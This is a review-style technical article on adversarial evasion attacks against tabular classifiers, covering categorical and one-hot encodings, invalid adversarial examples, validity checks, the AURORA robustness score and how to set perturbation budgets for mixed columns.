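# Adversarial attacks on categorical, one-hot and integer features in tabular classifiers

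## Discrete columns, their encodings and the attacker's problem

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. The attack happens at test time and leaves the model unchanged, whereas in poisoning the attacker tampers with the training data. Spam filters were among the first known targets. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers showed in 2004 that linear filters had adversarial examples, and in 2013 two groups independently found how to produce them for neural networks by following gradients. Image classifiers then became the usual target. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, cite an estimate that 70 to 80 percent of the research concerns deep networks and mostly images.

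Banks, hospitals and network operators often use classifiers on table rows, or records, such as a loan application or the log of one network connection. Many columns accept only certain values. A connection uses one protocol or another, and an applicant has missed a whole number of payments. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) write in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* that an image consists of many inputs of the same kind, while a table has few columns of different types and ranges, so people notice an altered value more easily in a table.

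### Access and the gradient

How an attacker searches depends on what he can learn about the model. With white-box access, he can compute the model's gradients, which measure how much the output would rise or fall with a tiny change in each input number. With score-based access, he can submit records and read the output scores, such as a probability of fraud. With label-only access, which NIST calls decision-based, he sees only the predicted label for each record he submits. Some attackers have intermediate access, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its parameters. Anyone without gradients can also train a substitute model, attack it and hope that the result carries over to the original. Testers have good reason to assume white-box access because it is the worst case, although real attackers more often have only queries.

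Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies and counted 61 different attacks on tabular models. Of these, 32 need only queries or a substitute model, 23 are white-box and six lie in between. They attribute the preference for attacks that don't need full access to the model to realism. A second reason is probably that ensembles of decision trees are popular for tabular data and have no useful gradient, even for an attacker with full access.

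For images, the gradient does nearly all the work. Madry and colleagues made projected gradient descent the standard attack with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it arguably the most widely used attack of its kind. One step looks like this:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

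Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the loss. The attacker moves each pixel by a small amount α in that direction, and the projection Π brings back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value. For example, with a step of 0.01 and a limit of 0.03, a pixel of brightness 0.50 that is repeatedly pushed upward moves to 0.51, 0.52 and then 0.53, where it stays until the direction changes. These are all valid brightnesses, but the same step in a column that counts late payments would change 2 to 2.01, which is not a possible count.

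### Kinds of column and what encodings do to them

A binary column has two values, such as yes and no. A categorical feature, such as protocol, country or job type, is a column whose values are names without an order. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, stress that these values are also mutually exclusive. Ordered columns have ranks but no distances. "Medium" lies between "low" and "high", but we can't tell whether it lies halfway. Integer columns have both order and distance, but they allow only whole numbers. They usually also have a range, such as 0 to 120 for age, an example given by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

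The type follows from what the column means, whatever the file format. A postcode stored as a number is still categorical.

Most models compute with numbers, so the names have to be encoded as numbers first. The table shows one record of a network connection under three common encodings. The record and the embedding values are invented.

| Column and its values | This record | One-hot | Integer code | Embedding |
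|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service (dns, ftp, http, smtp) | ftp | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.4, 0.7 |
| Encrypted (no, yes) | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alert level (low, medium, high) | medium | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.5, −0.6 |
| Failed logins (0, 1, 2, ...) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

One-hot encoding gives every category its own coordinate, with a 1 for the current category and a 0 for the others. The coordinates of one feature form a one-hot group. Replacing one category with another is called a swap, and it changes two coordinates. For example, replacing ftp with http changes the group from 0, 1, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 1, 0. All categories are equally far apart, which suits the service column but loses the order of the categories in the alert column.

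One-hot encoding also makes records very wide. A record with 20 features of 1,103 categories each becomes 22,060 coordinates, of which exactly 20 are 1. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that replacing one category with another is always a large jump of fixed size, while a numeric feature can change by very little. An attack that changes the coordinates freely can also give a feature half a category, or two at once. In a valid record, every feature has a value that its column allows, encoded correctly.

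Integer codes avoid the width of one-hot encoding, but they impose an unintended order. *OrdinalEncoder*, in the Python library scikit-learn, turns each feature into a single column of integers, from 0 to the number of categories minus one. *Encoding of categorical variables*, teaching material from the French research institute Inria, warns that downstream models will treat the order 0 < 1 < 2 as meaningful, although the tool sorts the names alphabetically by default. In the example, http gets the code 2, between ftp (1) and smtp (3), although web traffic is not halfway between file transfer and mail. An attack that increases the code from 1 reaches http before smtp only because of the alphabetical order. The problem is worse in the alert column, where the levels have a natural order but the alphabetical codes (high 0, low 1, medium 2) put "low" in the middle. An analyst can supply the right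 order by hand, which is sensible for sizes such as S, M, L and XL, but services have no right order.

An embedding is a learned vector of real numbers that represents a category. Kireev and colleagues write it as a matrix Q times the one-hot group. Q has one column per category, so multiplying it by 0, 1, 0, 0 selects the second column. The numbers in Q are set during training, and two categories may end up close together because the model learned to treat them similarly, or by accident. When a feature has many categories, the vectors are much shorter than one-hot groups. The difficulty for an attacker is that the embedding space is continuous, but almost none of its points represent a category. If four services are embedded in a plane, for example, only four points in it represent a service.

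Numeric columns can also be made discrete. Kireev and colleagues divide them into intervals and treat each interval as a category, a common practice with tree models. An attacker then gains nothing by moving a value within its interval.

### The problem and the number of candidates

The encoding is the model builder's choice, and one can state the attacker's problem without it. Let x be a record with n features and y its correct label. Let S(x) be the set of valid records that the attacker could submit instead. In the notation used here, the formulation of Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, is:

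maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ k

The classifier is f, and the expression with the subscript 0 counts the features whose values differ between the two records. Swapping one category for another counts as one change, although it alters two coordinates of the one-hot group. The budget k is the maximum number of features the attack may change. Other restrictions go into S(x). For example, if the attacker cannot alter a date of birth, that column keeps its value in every candidate. A count of features is a crude budget because it ignores how hard each change is to make and what it means. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, instead look for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

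How many candidates are there? With d values per feature, the attacker first chooses which k features to change, in C(n, k) ways, and then gives each of them one of its d − 1 other values. That makes

C(n, k) · (d − 1)ᵏ

records with exactly k changes. A dataset of reports from an intrusion prevention system, which both Xu and colleagues and Bao and colleagues use, has the dimensions mentioned above: each report consists of 20 log entries, and each entry can take 1,103 values. One change allows 20 × 1,102 = 22,040 different records. Two changes allow 190 × 1,102², about 231 million, and three about 1.5 trillion.

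If only one change is allowed, a tester who owns the model can try every possible change and find out for certain whether any of them alters the model's prediction. An outsider may not be able to make that many queries. For comparison, NIST reports that recent query-based attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical when the attacker can make more than one change. Xu and colleagues timed a brute-force search that picks out the most influential features and then tries every combination of their values. It took an average of 38.5 seconds with a budget of one change and 2,028 seconds with two. With three, it ran for more than ten hours. The search needs roughly nd + dᵏ model runs per record, which comes to about 23,000 for one change and 1.24 million for two. This 53-fold increase matches the increase in measured time. At that rate, three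 changes would take about 26 days, even though the search has already discarded most of the features.

### Why the general problem is hard

A problem can be easy even with a huge number of candidates. If the model is linear, each swap shifts the score by a fixed amount regardless of the other features, so the attacker can find the best swap for each feature, sort these swaps by their effect and take the top k. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove that this method also works for the linear approximation of any differentiable classifier around the original record. However, the approximation may be poor after a swap, because a swap moves the input far from that record.

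The real problem is difficult because swaps interact. Two swaps that have no effect separately can flip the classifier's prediction when combined, and a swap that looked very effective can become useless once another is made. The attacker therefore cannot work out the effect of a combination from the effects of its individual swaps.

Lei and colleagues show that finding the best attack is NP-hard in general. Roughly, a method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of famous problems for which nobody knows a quick general method. Their proof uses one of these, subset sum, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. They turn each number into a feature with two categories, one that contributes the number to a total and one that contributes zero, and make the score highest when the total equals the target. For the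 numbers 3, 5 and 9 and the target 12, the best attack sets the 5's feature to its zero category and keeps the 3 and the 9. A method that always found the best attack quickly, even with hundreds of long numbers, would therefore solve subset sum quickly too.

Tree ensembles are no easier to attack in the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues start from a list of logical conditions such as "A or not B or C" and build one small tree for each. A tree outputs +1 if its condition holds and minus the number of trees if it fails, so a single failure makes the sum negative. The ensemble's score is therefore positive only for an input that satisfies every condition, and finding such an input is another problem with no known fast solution. This makes it hard to find any input that gets the desired verdict, even without a budget.

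Both proofs rely on specially constructed models. Kantchelian and colleagues note that normally trained ensembles may be easy to evade in practice, so hardness does not protect a classifier. It does mean that, for larger budgets, one should not expect a fast method that is certain to find an attack whenever one exists.

### A four-feature example

Suppose a record has four features, each with categories A, B and C. In every feature, A has weight +0.5, B has weight −0.5 and C has weight 0. A linear model adds the weights of the record's four categories and a bias of −1.1. The record currently has A in every feature, so it scores 4 × 0.5 − 1.1 = 0.9. The attacker wants a score below 0.

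A swap from A to B lowers the score by 1.0, to −0.1, and succeeds. A swap from A to C lowers it by only 0.5, to 0.4, and fails. Since there are four features with two alternatives each, the record has eight neighbours at a distance of one swap, and half of them are successful attacks. In all there are 3⁴ = 81 valid records:

| Features changed | Valid records | Score below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
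| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |

In one-hot encoding the record has 12 coordinates, and the gradient of the score is the weight vector, which is 0.5, −0.5, 0 repeated four times. An attacker with white-box access can read the best swap directly from the gradient. An attacker with label-only access can try the eight neighbours one by one and will succeed within five attempts. A method that needs two changes here, or reports that the record is safe, has missed four successful single-swap attacks.

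## Invalid encodings and how to detect them

An attack designed for images treats an encoded record as a list of numbers and may change any of them. Without adaptation to tabular data, it produces vectors that encode no valid record. The table shows the possible faults for a network connection with three failed logins and the service ftp, encoded as 0, 1, 0, 0 in the order dns, ftp, http, smtp.

| Fault | Example | Why no record has this encoding |
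|---|---|---|
| Fractional categories | 0, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | The service would be partly ftp and partly http |
| Several active categories | 0, 1, 1, 0 | The service would be ftp and http at once |
| No active category | 0, 0, 0, 0 | The connection would have no service |
| Values outside 0 to 1 | 0, 1.1, −0.1, 0 | A bit can only be 0 or 1 |
| Non-integer count | 3.1 failed logins | Logins come in whole numbers |
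| Embedding without a category | −0.3, 0.6 | The vector for ftp is −0.4, 0.7, and no other service lies here |

Integer codes have similar faults. A code of 1.3 lies between ftp and http, and a code of 4 lies beyond the last service.

All these faults arise because the attack moves each coordinate separately. Suppose the loss rises with the coordinates for dns and http and falls with those for ftp and smtp. A gradient step of size 0.1 then turns 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, −0.1. Clipping the values to between 0 and 1 removes the negative number but leaves three services partly active. Switching to another service requires lowering ftp by exactly 1 and raising exactly one other coordinate by 1, and the gradient step does not enforce this.

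Attacks that alter only a few coordinates also break one-hot groups. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) changes only the most influential coordinates. Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, applied JSMA to a recorded denial-of-service attack, and it activated destination port 88 while port 80 stayed active. In another record, JSMA combined the protocols TCP and ICMP. OnePixel changes a single coordinate, so it can never swap one category for another, which requires changing two.

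In the four-feature example, switching off the active bits of two features and setting no others gives a score of 2 × 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.1. No record can produce this encoding, because two of its features have no category, even though the score looks like a successful attack. Swapping one category for another in a single feature also changes two coordinates, so counting changed coordinates would not detect the invalid encoding.

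Invalid values can also make a safe record look vulnerable. If category B did not exist, the best single swap would be from A to C, which would leave the score at 0.4. Setting one active bit to the invalid value −1 would still lower the score to −0.1.

Whether an attacker can use such a vector depends on where the encoding takes place. If a system receives the name "ftp" and encodes it itself, its encoder writes a single 1 into the group, and no service name on its list can produce 0, 1, 1, 0. A tester who edits the encoded vector directly can therefore create inputs that an outside attacker cannot. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing detector with a binary column for whether a web page uses the "mailto" function. An attack may set this column to 0.5, but it is unclear what page could have that value. If a system accepts encoded vectors from outside,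 an attacker can send any vector, and the owner should reject invalid ones before they reach the model.

### When an all-zero group is valid

Some encoders produce all-zero groups by design. By default, scikit-learn's *OneHotEncoder* raises an error for a category that was absent from the training data. If the user sets it to ignore unknown categories, it encodes them as all zeros and decodes them as "None". An attacker can then produce an empty group by submitting an unknown category name, if the application accepts such names. With this setting, an attacker can actually obtain the score of −0.1 in the four-feature example by entering an unknown category in two of the features.

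The user can also make the encoder drop the first category of each feature. The service group then has three coordinates, for ftp, http and smtp, and 0, 0, 0 means dns. If the encoder also ignores unknown categories, an unknown service gets the same encoding as dns, and scikit-learn decodes both as dns. A tester has to know the encoder's settings before calling an all-zero group invalid.

### How common invalid examples are

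Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, ran seven attacks against neural networks trained on three network datasets and checked every adversarial example for several faults. These are the shares of faulty examples on one of the datasets, UNSW-NB15:

| Attack | Value out of range | Binary value not 0 or 1 | Several categories |
|---|---|---|---|
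| FGSM (one gradient step) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BIM (repeated gradient steps) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool (aims at the nearest boundary) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest Euclidean distance | 99.6% | 99.97% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest maximum change | 93.2% | 93.4% | 48.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, fewest changed coordinates | 32.8% | 15.2% | 0.02% |
| JSMA | 6.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% |

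A single check is not enough to detect invalid encodings. The Euclidean version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, never activated several categories at once, yet nearly all its examples were invalid. JSMA mostly kept features within their ranges but broke the one-hot groups in two thirds of its examples.

The figures for out-of-range values are probably somewhat too high. Merzouk ran the attacks without clipping and used the smallest and largest values in the test data as the limits, although values just beyond them may be possible. Some values were impossible regardless of those limits, such as a connection lasting −22 seconds in one example and a "time to live" of 474 in another, where the field can hold at most 255.

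In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) also tested seven attacks and found that up to 80.3% of the examples were invalid. They rounded binary values before checking them, so a value of 0.9 counted as 1. This probably explains why Carlini–Wagner had the lowest share of invalid examples in their test, while examples from its Euclidean version were almost always invalid in Merzouk's. After they removed the invalid examples, the measured damage fell by between 52% and 99.8% for most attacks.

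Grini and colleagues conclude that unadapted attacks overstate a model's vulnerability. However, filtering out invalid successes can understate it, because the filter does not recover valid successes that the attack missed. In the four-feature example, an attack may stop as soon as it has emptied two groups and reached −0.1. The filter then removes this result and the record appears safe, although four single swaps would have worked.

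### A2PM and the AURORA study

The Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM), which Vitorino and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids invalid encodings by building new records from values in existing data. It uses two kinds of change, both adapted separately to each class:

- **Numeric columns.** A2PM records the minimum m and the maximum M of a column and changes a value by (M − m) · ε, where ε is a random number, by default between 0.1 and 0.3. It caps the result at m and M, and the user can restrict a column to whole numbers. If failed logins range from 0 to 10 and ε is 0.2, three logins become one or five.
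- **Categorical columns.** A2PM records which values occur together and replaces the current combination with another recorded one, chosen at random. The user can lock columns that must not change, and A2PM then picks only combinations that fit them.

In one test record, A2PM replaced the connection state "OTH" and the history "BC" with "S0" and "SYN", a combination already found in other records of the same attack class. JSMA and OnePixel both activated the state "S3" but left "OTH" active, so the record had two connection states at once, which is invalid in a one-hot encoding.

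On office network data, a single round of A2PM lowered a random forest's accuracy from over 99% by about 33 percentage points. On data from connected devices, another forest's accuracy settled at about 86%. A failed A2PM attack does not prove that a classifier is robust, because A2PM chooses at random and misses valid combinations that are absent from its data.

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) used AURORA, their open-source testing tool, to compare A2PM with unadapted attacks. Their model was CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, trained to recognise network intrusions in the GeNIS dataset from two numeric features (bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categorical ones (protocol and connection state). They attacked 1,000 random test records, of which the model classified 99.3% correctly.

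Two of the attacks, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, need only predicted labels. Both start from a heavily altered input that the model gets wrong and move it towards the original record. The team ran each attack in its original form and with a final repair step, which rounds integer columns and sets the highest value in each one-hot group to 1 and the others to 0.

| Attack | Predictions changed, original form | Predictions changed, repaired |
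|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% |
| A2PM | needs no repair | 89.2% |

ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's scores, found nothing, probably because tiny changes rarely alter the output of a tree.

The unrepaired HopSkipJump examples were far from any real record. Coordinates of the connection state, which should be 0 or 1, reached 247,739. The 1,000 examples had more than 8,000 active states in total, although a valid record can have only one. A tree typically compares such a coordinate with a threshold such as 0.5, so 247,739 has the same effect as 1. The model therefore probably misclassified the examples because many states were active at once, which leads to branches that no real record reaches together.

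The model was vulnerable even though the invalid examples were useless as attacks, since correctly encoded records changed even more predictions than the invalid ones in the A2PM result. The drop from 81.8% to 42.9% therefore does not mean that about half of the apparent vulnerability was an artefact. The repaired attacks performed poorly because their search ignored the encoding, and the repair could then move a record back to the correct side of the boundary. Better rounding can recover some of these losses.

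The attacks did not have a common budget, so the percentages don't rank them fairly. Still, A2PM won with smaller changes than repaired HopSkipJump. Its typical distance from the original was 2.05, about one swap, compared with 4.0. However, the intrusions it altered may no longer work as intrusions, because Silva and colleagues let A2PM change the protocol, which Vitorino and colleagues had locked to prevent this.

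### Why invalid attacks produced a better robustness score

AURORA also gives each model a robustness score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 − (T + M + D) / 3

T is the success rate of attacks that aim for a particular class, here "benign". M is the share of predictions that change, and D is the relative loss of accuracy. All three are percentages. The worst-case score uses the strongest attack for each metric. AURORA reduces T and M when the adversarial examples are far from the original records, but it doesn't change D.

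The model scored 13 in the worst case with valid attacks and 73 with the original, invalid ones. The table shows how these scores arise. The other two scores are calculated from the published figures.

| Attacks included | T | M | D | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired attacks and A2PM | 84.5 | 89.2 | 88.6 | 13 |
| Repaired attacks without A2PM | 48.3 | 42.9 | 42.3 | 56 |
| Original attacks, with penalty | 0.14 | 0.12 | 81.1 | 73 |
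| Original attacks, without penalty | 100 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 12 |

The penalty removes almost all of the invalid attacks' successes, and the formula then counts the missing successes as robustness, even though an invalid attack is not evidence for or against robustness. Silva and colleagues warn against taking the high score at face value and present it as an example of how a user can misjudge a model. The comparison is also uneven, because only the valid set includes A2PM. Without A2PM, the gap between valid and invalid attacks shrinks from 60 points to 17.

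The penalty itself has weak foundations. It multiplies T and M by a weight w that depends on the distance d between adversarial and original records and on a threshold t:

- w = 1 if d ≤ t
- w = 1 − 0.9 (d − t) / t if t < d ≤ 2t
- w = t / (20 (d − 1.5t)) if d > 2t

The threshold t allows a distance of 2, or one swap, for each categorical feature and adds the absolute median of each numeric column. For the original HopSkipJump attack, the distance d was 147.22 and t was 4.03. This gives a weight of about 0.0014, which reduces 81.8% to 0.12%.

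This rule mainly measures distance, which doesn't determine whether a record is valid. AURORA applies an extra penalty for invalid one-hot groups only when the distance exceeds the threshold, so an invalid record close to the original keeps its full weight.

In an earlier version of the tool, the units of the numeric columns determined whether invalid examples counted. Silva (2025), in *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested a CatBoost model on 100 records with unscaled numeric columns. Large values in one column raised the threshold to 1,277,308. The invalid Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump examples changed 73% and 76% of the predictions, but their distances were only 474 and 802, so they received no penalty. A2PM's only successful example was valid but lost more than a third of its weight. For a neural network with scaled data, the threshold was 12.08, and the penalty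 cut HopSkipJump's success from 100% to 0.14%.

The 2026 version reduces this problem by scaling the numeric features. However, it still applies one weight to all of an attack's examples, based on their median distance. If 60% of the successes are valid and 40% are far off, the median may look normal, and the invalid ones count too. If the proportions are reversed, the valid successes also lose their weight. One published value contradicts the formula, since the penalty reportedly raised the repaired Boundary Attack's result from 9.4% to 10.2%, although no weight can exceed 1.

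It is better to check validity separately from distance. A valid example should count as a success if it stays within the budget, but an invalid one should never count, however close it is to the original.

### A validity checklist

The checks below need the fitted encoder and a description of every column. They apply to each adversarial example separately because averages can hide faults. For example, if a one-hot group has no active bits in one record and two in another, the average is one, the same as for valid records.

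1. **Bits and group sums.** Check that every one-hot coordinate is exactly 0 or 1 and that every group adds up to 1. Both checks are necessary, since 0, 0.6, 0.4, 0 has the right sum and 0, 1, 1, 0 contains only zeros and ones. Allow a sum of 0 only if the encoder uses it for a dropped, missing or unknown category.
2. **Ranges.** Compare each number with the limits that follow from the column's meaning. The smallest and largest values in a sample are only a substitute.
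3. **Integrality.** Undo any scaling first, then check that counts are whole numbers. In Silva's test of the neural network, the repair step skipped this because the scaled columns no longer contained integers, so even the "constrained" examples could have fractional counts.
4. **Codes and embeddings.** Check that each integer code is on the encoder's list and that each embedding vector belongs to a category in the embedding table.
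5. **Decode and re-encode.** Turn the vector back into names and counts, encode these again and compare the result with the vector. Decoding alone proves little, because a decoder that picks the largest value in each group turns 0, 0.6, 0.4, 0 into "ftp" without complaint. Re-encoding gives 0, 1, 0, 0, and the difference exposes the fault.
6. **Classify again.** Run the model on the re-encoded record and count a success only if the prediction is still wrong. If the tester has repaired the record, the number of changed features also has to be counted again.

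The success rate is then the number of records with a valid, successful attack within the budget, divided by the number of records attacked. Dividing by the number of valid examples instead would give a 100% success rate to an attack that produced only one valid example, if that example succeeded.

Even a correctly encoded record can be impossible because its values don't fit together. Merzouk gives the example of SSH over UDP, and stresses that passing the checks is necessary but not sufficient. Grini and colleagues therefore listed the services that each protocol allows. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead automatically extract rules from the data about which conditions cannot hold together. Such rules can let impossible records through or reject real ones, so a tester should check them against both kinds of record before using them as a filter.

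## Setting a budget for changes to mixed columns

The budget limits how much an attack may change a record, since a valid record can differ so much from the original that a tester would not count it as an attack. For images, the budget is usually a maximum value for a norm, which measures the difference between two inputs as one number. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the inputs, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate.

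A category swap lowers one coordinate of a one-hot group by 1 and raises another by 1. The table compares the swap with a change of 0.1 in a numeric column scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | One swap | Numeric change of 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed coordinates | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| L2 | √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 | 0.1 | 14 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Flipping a yes/no column stored as a single bit is a change of size 1 under all three norms, so it is smaller than a one-hot category swap under L1 and L2 only because of how the column is encoded.

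### One radius for all columns

An L2 radius of 0.5 rules out every swap. If the tester raises it to 1.42 to allow one, an attacker who makes no swap can use the whole radius on numeric columns, moving two of them from their minimum to their maximum or 20 of them by almost a third of their range each. An L-infinity radius must be at least 1 to allow any swap, but a radius of 1 allows swaps in every feature at once and leaves the numeric columns limited only by their range.

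*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* describes this dilemma, but using a single radius is still common. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) chose the L2 norm because they considered it suitable for both numeric and categorical features, and they set the radius to 0.5 for all four datasets. If the categories are one-hot encoded with plain zeros and ones, changing one category to another always exceeds this radius, so the results measure robustness only to changes in the other columns.

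*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests models that classify a record using labelled examples supplied alongside it. The attack may change any feature, but only by 0.05 to 0.50 in standardised units, which usually means standard deviations. A column of zeros and ones has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so changing a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, takes at least two standard deviations. These budgets would therefore be too small to change any value in such a column.

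### What attacks changed under these norms

In 2024, He and colleagues measured which columns such attacks actually alter. They ran five attacks on five datasets, three of which have categorical features. FGSM and PGD (projected gradient descent) had an L-infinity limit of 0.3, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner looked for a small L2 distance without a fixed limit. These are the results for a neural network on Adult, a census dataset with four numeric and eight categorical features:

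| Attack | Success rate | Features changed | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.7% | 3.7 | 0.57 |
| PGD | 85.2% | 3.7 | 0.57 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 45.2% | 3.1 | 0.19 |
| DeepFool | 84.5% | 4.7 | 0.96 |

The averages include failed attempts, which may partly explain the short distance for Carlini–Wagner.

The number of changed features, which He and colleagues call sparsity, was close to the number of numeric columns. On the other mixed datasets, FGSM changed about 4.3 features of German credit records, which have five numeric columns, and 3.9 features of the COMPAS records on reoffending, which have four. Counts for each column show that the attacks altered mainly numeric columns and left the categorical ones almost untouched. The distances, or proximity, fit this pattern. If 3.7 numeric columns each move by 0.3, the L2 distance is 0.3 × √3.7 ≈ 0.58, close to the measured 0.57. A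 single category swap would have made it at least 1.41.

FGSM and PGD never changed sex, race or marital status, which He and colleagues wanted attacks to leave alone. The researchers attribute this to one-hot encoding, since neither attack has a rule protecting these columns. If each value can change by at most 0.3, the active bit stays at 0.7 or more and the others at 0.3 or less, so picking the largest value returns the original category. The category can change only if the limit is above 0.5. Even then, the decoded record differs from the original by 1 in two bits, which exceeds any limit below 1.

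DeepFool had no limit on its changes. It altered marital status in 16.8% of the Adult records and race in 10%. In one COMPAS record, it lowered the age from 80 to 18, raised the number of prior offences from 0 to 38 and changed the race.

For the attacks without a limit, successful examples tended to lie farther from the original than failed ones, so there was a trade-off between effectiveness and closeness. He et al. considered it impractical to search for the best budget for every dataset. They didn't test any attack designed for categorical features, so their results don't show that categorical columns are safe.

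In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) later replaced the single limit with seven values from 0.01 to 1. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* shows that the same limit can produce conspicuous examples on one dataset but not on another. With a limit of 0.5, none of FGSM's examples against a neural network were statistical outliers on electricity data, but all of them were on phishing data.

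### Four other budgets, applied to one record

Suppose a lender receives an application with five features: the device is an Android phone, the job type is "employed", and the applicant has two children, an income of $2,000 and an account that is 100 days old. The ranges are 0 to 10 children, $0 to $10,000 and 0 to 2,000 days. An attacker considers three changes:

- **A:** use an iPhone instead of the Android phone.
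- **B:** raise the income to $3,000.
- **C:** raise the income to $9,000 and the account age to 1,500 days.

In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) price a change of device at $0.10 and each extra dollar of income at $1. The record used here is invented, and so is the price of $0.05 per day for account age.

| Measure | A | B | C |
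|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Changed features | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Largest numeric change, as a share of the range | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Gower's distance | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attacker's cost | $0.10 | $1,000 | $7,070 |

The new phone is a bigger change in L2 distance than a rise in income from $2,000 to $9,000 combined with almost four extra years of account age, even though it is by far the smallest change when measured by cost.

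The budget k from the attacker's problem above limits the number of features changed. It suits an attacker who needs separate access to each column and can then enter any value. A budget of two features would allow even C.

**A numeric limit plus a feature count.** This budget has two conditions:

|xⱼ′ − xⱼ| ≤ ε · Rⱼ for every ordered column j, and at most k changed features

Rⱼ is the range of column j. Swaps count only toward the number of changed features, so allowing them no longer loosens the numeric limit. Ben-Tov and colleagues set ε to 1/30 and, instead of fixing k, reduce the number of changed features as far as they can. With that ε, the income in the example can change by at most $333, which allows A and rules out B and C.

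The assumed attacker can make a few kinds of changes, each of them small. In tests of Ben-Tov and colleagues' attack, successful examples that also satisfied their data rules changed 15 to 30% of the features on average. The team also rebuilt real phishing pages by hand to match the altered records. Because of the limit on numeric changes, they needed to change only a few characters of a web address, whereas a drastic change might have required a new domain. Changing few features also meant they needed fewer kinds of edits, for example edits to the links alone.

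**Gower's distance.** This measure averages a difference dᵢ over all n features:

G(x, x′) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

For a numeric column, dᵢ is |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| / Rᵢ. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. He et al. suggest this distance as an alternative to norms on one-hot vectors. It doesn't depend on the encoding, but it assumes that all swaps are equally hard and that each takes as much effort as moving a numeric column across its whole range. A budget of 0.20, just large enough to allow A, would also let an applicant raise his income from nothing to $10,000. This is stricter than the L2 radius, which lets two columns move across their whole ranges, but the imbalance between categorical and numeric changes remains.

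AURORA's distance threshold has a similar problem. In the test by Silva and colleagues, the threshold was 4.03, and the two categorical features accounted for 4 of that. An attack that changed neither of them could use the full 4.03 on two numeric columns without a penalty.

**A cost for each change.** The attacker pays for every altered feature, and the total must stay within his budget B:

c₁(x₁, x₁′) + c₂(x₂, x₂′) + … + cₙ(xₙ, xₙ′) ≤ B

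With $20 to spend, he can afford only A.

Gradient methods also need a cost for fractional one-hot groups. Kireev and colleagues multiply half the L1 norm of the change by the cost of the feature's least costly swap. A complete swap has an L1 norm of 2, so the formula assigns it exactly that minimum cost. If some swaps in the feature cost more, the formula underestimates them, and the tester has to recalculate the true cost of the final record.

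### Whole numbers and one-way columns

After dividing by the range, adding one child counts as much as adding $1,000 of income, because each is a tenth of its column's range. With a limit of 1/30 of the range, the number of children can't change at all, because a step of 1 exceeds the limit in any integer column whose range is below 30. A step of 1 is negligible in a column for bytes sent. If one huge transfer raises that column's range to 3 billion bytes, the limit allows a change of 100 million bytes, even for a connection that sent only 5,000.

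It is better to set limits for integer columns in the column's own units, such as one child or 10% more bytes. The cost of a change can also be nonlinear. Kireev and colleagues allow any cost of the form K · |ψ(x) − ψ(x′)|, where K is a constant and ψ is an invertible function. If ψ is a logarithm, doubling the number of bytes costs the same for a small transfer as for a large one.

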